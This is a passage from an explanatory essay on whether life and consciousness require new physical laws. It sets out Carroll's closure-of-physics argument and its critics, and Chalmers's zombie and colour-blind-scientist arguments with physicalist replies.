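- Experiments would have found any particle that could push noticeably on ordinary atoms. In quantum field theory, an interaction that lets a particle bounce off an electron also lets collisions between electrons and their antiparticles create that particle. Anything still undiscovered must interact too weakly, weigh too much or vanish too quickly to matter in a living body.

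If the premises are right, the physics of the body is closed, meaning nothing outside that physics changes how the body's atoms move. This is compatible with everything Bedau, Dennett and Anderson say, since Carroll does not claim that anyone can derive biology from the Core Theory. But a closed physics rules out Broad's laws for living behaviour and any law of information that would make atoms depart from their predicted paths.

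*General Relativity, Mental Causation, and Energy Conservation* (2019) examines an earlier version of Carroll's argument, from 2011, which used the Dirac equation for electrons. Carroll argued that anyone who believes an immaterial soul acts on the body must think this equation is wrong even at everyday energies. The 2019 paper largely agrees that experiments would have found any field or particle that carried mental influences. It is more sceptical of Carroll's remark that a nonphysical cause would overthrow everything in modern physics, and suggests that physicists would be surprised to hear that some of the basic theorems of physics were at stake.

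The easiest premise to question is that the Core Theory holds inside organisms as it does elsewhere. *Possible Superluminal Propagation inside Conscious Beings* (2020) argues that there is virtually no direct evidence on whether the theory fully describes conscious beings. Physicists may be like the Game of Life player who confirmed the rule for all 512 arrangements of a cell and its neighbors in small patterns but never tested it in a glider gun.

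Some evidence suggests that living bodies follow the known laws of physics. Hospital MRI scanners work because hydrogen nuclei in a living brain respond to magnetic fields at practically the same frequency as those in a glass of water. Around 1900, Wilbur Atwater and Francis Benedict kept people in a sealed chamber for days and found that the energy their subjects gave off matched the energy from their food to within about 1 per cent. Neither test could detect a very small departure from these laws in a few nerve cells. The evidence is stronger for bacteria, because biochemists routinely extract their molecules and find that they carry out the same reactions in a test tube.

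An undiscovered exception to the laws of physics for organisms would have to be consistent with all these results. It would also require an electron's motion to depend on what kind of object the electron is in, and the Core Theory has no mechanism for this. The objection therefore shows that Carroll's conclusion is an extrapolation, but it gives no reason to expect the extrapolation to fail for life.

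### Chalmers on consciousness

David Chalmers, a philosopher of mind, agrees that neither life nor the Game of Life needs new laws. He points out that gliders are not strongly emergent, since the rule and the starting pattern entail them. He thinks the same is true of biology. Somebody who knew every physical fact and had unlimited reasoning power could deduce how an organism grows, feeds and reproduces, because these are all physical processes.

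He makes one exception, for consciousness. By this he means that there is something it feels like to be a certain system. He gives two reasons for thinking that no set of physical facts entails such feelings:

- A colour-blind scientist could know every physical fact about brains and still not be able to deduce what it is like to see red.
- It seems logically coherent that a world could be physically identical to ours and contain no consciousness at all. Philosophers call its inhabitants zombies.

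Chalmers thinks that an exact copy of a person's brain would, in our world, have the same experiences. He argues that physics does not entail this connection, so there must be further basic laws that link physical states to experiences, much like Broad's trans-ordinal laws.

New laws that add experiences to physical processes need not change the motion of any atom. If physics is closed, meaning that physical events have only physical causes, these laws only add experiences to what brains would do anyway. The experiences have no effect on behaviour, including what people say about them. William James objected to this kind of view in the nineteenth century. Burns hurt and food tastes good, which makes sense if pain and pleasure influence what animals do. If feelings had no effects, natural selection could not have matched them to what harms and helps us, so the match would be a coincidence.

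*Fundamental Physics, Existential Risks and Human Futures* (2026) takes James's argument, together with arguments for dualism and related views, as a reason to expect new laws of motion associated with consciousness. It reports a "significant, if not overwhelmingly high, credence" that such laws exist. They would add a new influence on matter, which directly contradicts Carroll's position. Chalmers leaves the question open. He suggests that if consciousness does affect matter, it most likely does so in quantum measurement, where, on some interpretations, a spread-out quantum state suddenly collapses to a definite result. Nobody has found a measurement whose result depends on whether a conscious being is involved.

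The main reply to Chalmers is that his argument infers too much about what exists from what we can deduce. Perhaps people can form the idea of what red looks like only by seeing red. The colour-blind scientist then could not deduce it even if seeing red is only a brain process. On this view, someone who sees red for the first time learns a new way to think about a physical fact they already knew. Zombies would be conceivable for the same reason, but not possible. Other physicalists deny that zombies are even conceivable once we think the idea through.

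Chalmers has answered that physicalists must then explain why brains have these special ideas. He argues that if zombies would have them too, the ideas don't explain consciousness, and if zombies wouldn't, physics doesn't explain the ideas. Physicalists dispute both halves of this answer. No experiment on behaviour can settle the dispute, because a zombie would by definition do and say everything its conscious twin does, including insisting that it was conscious.
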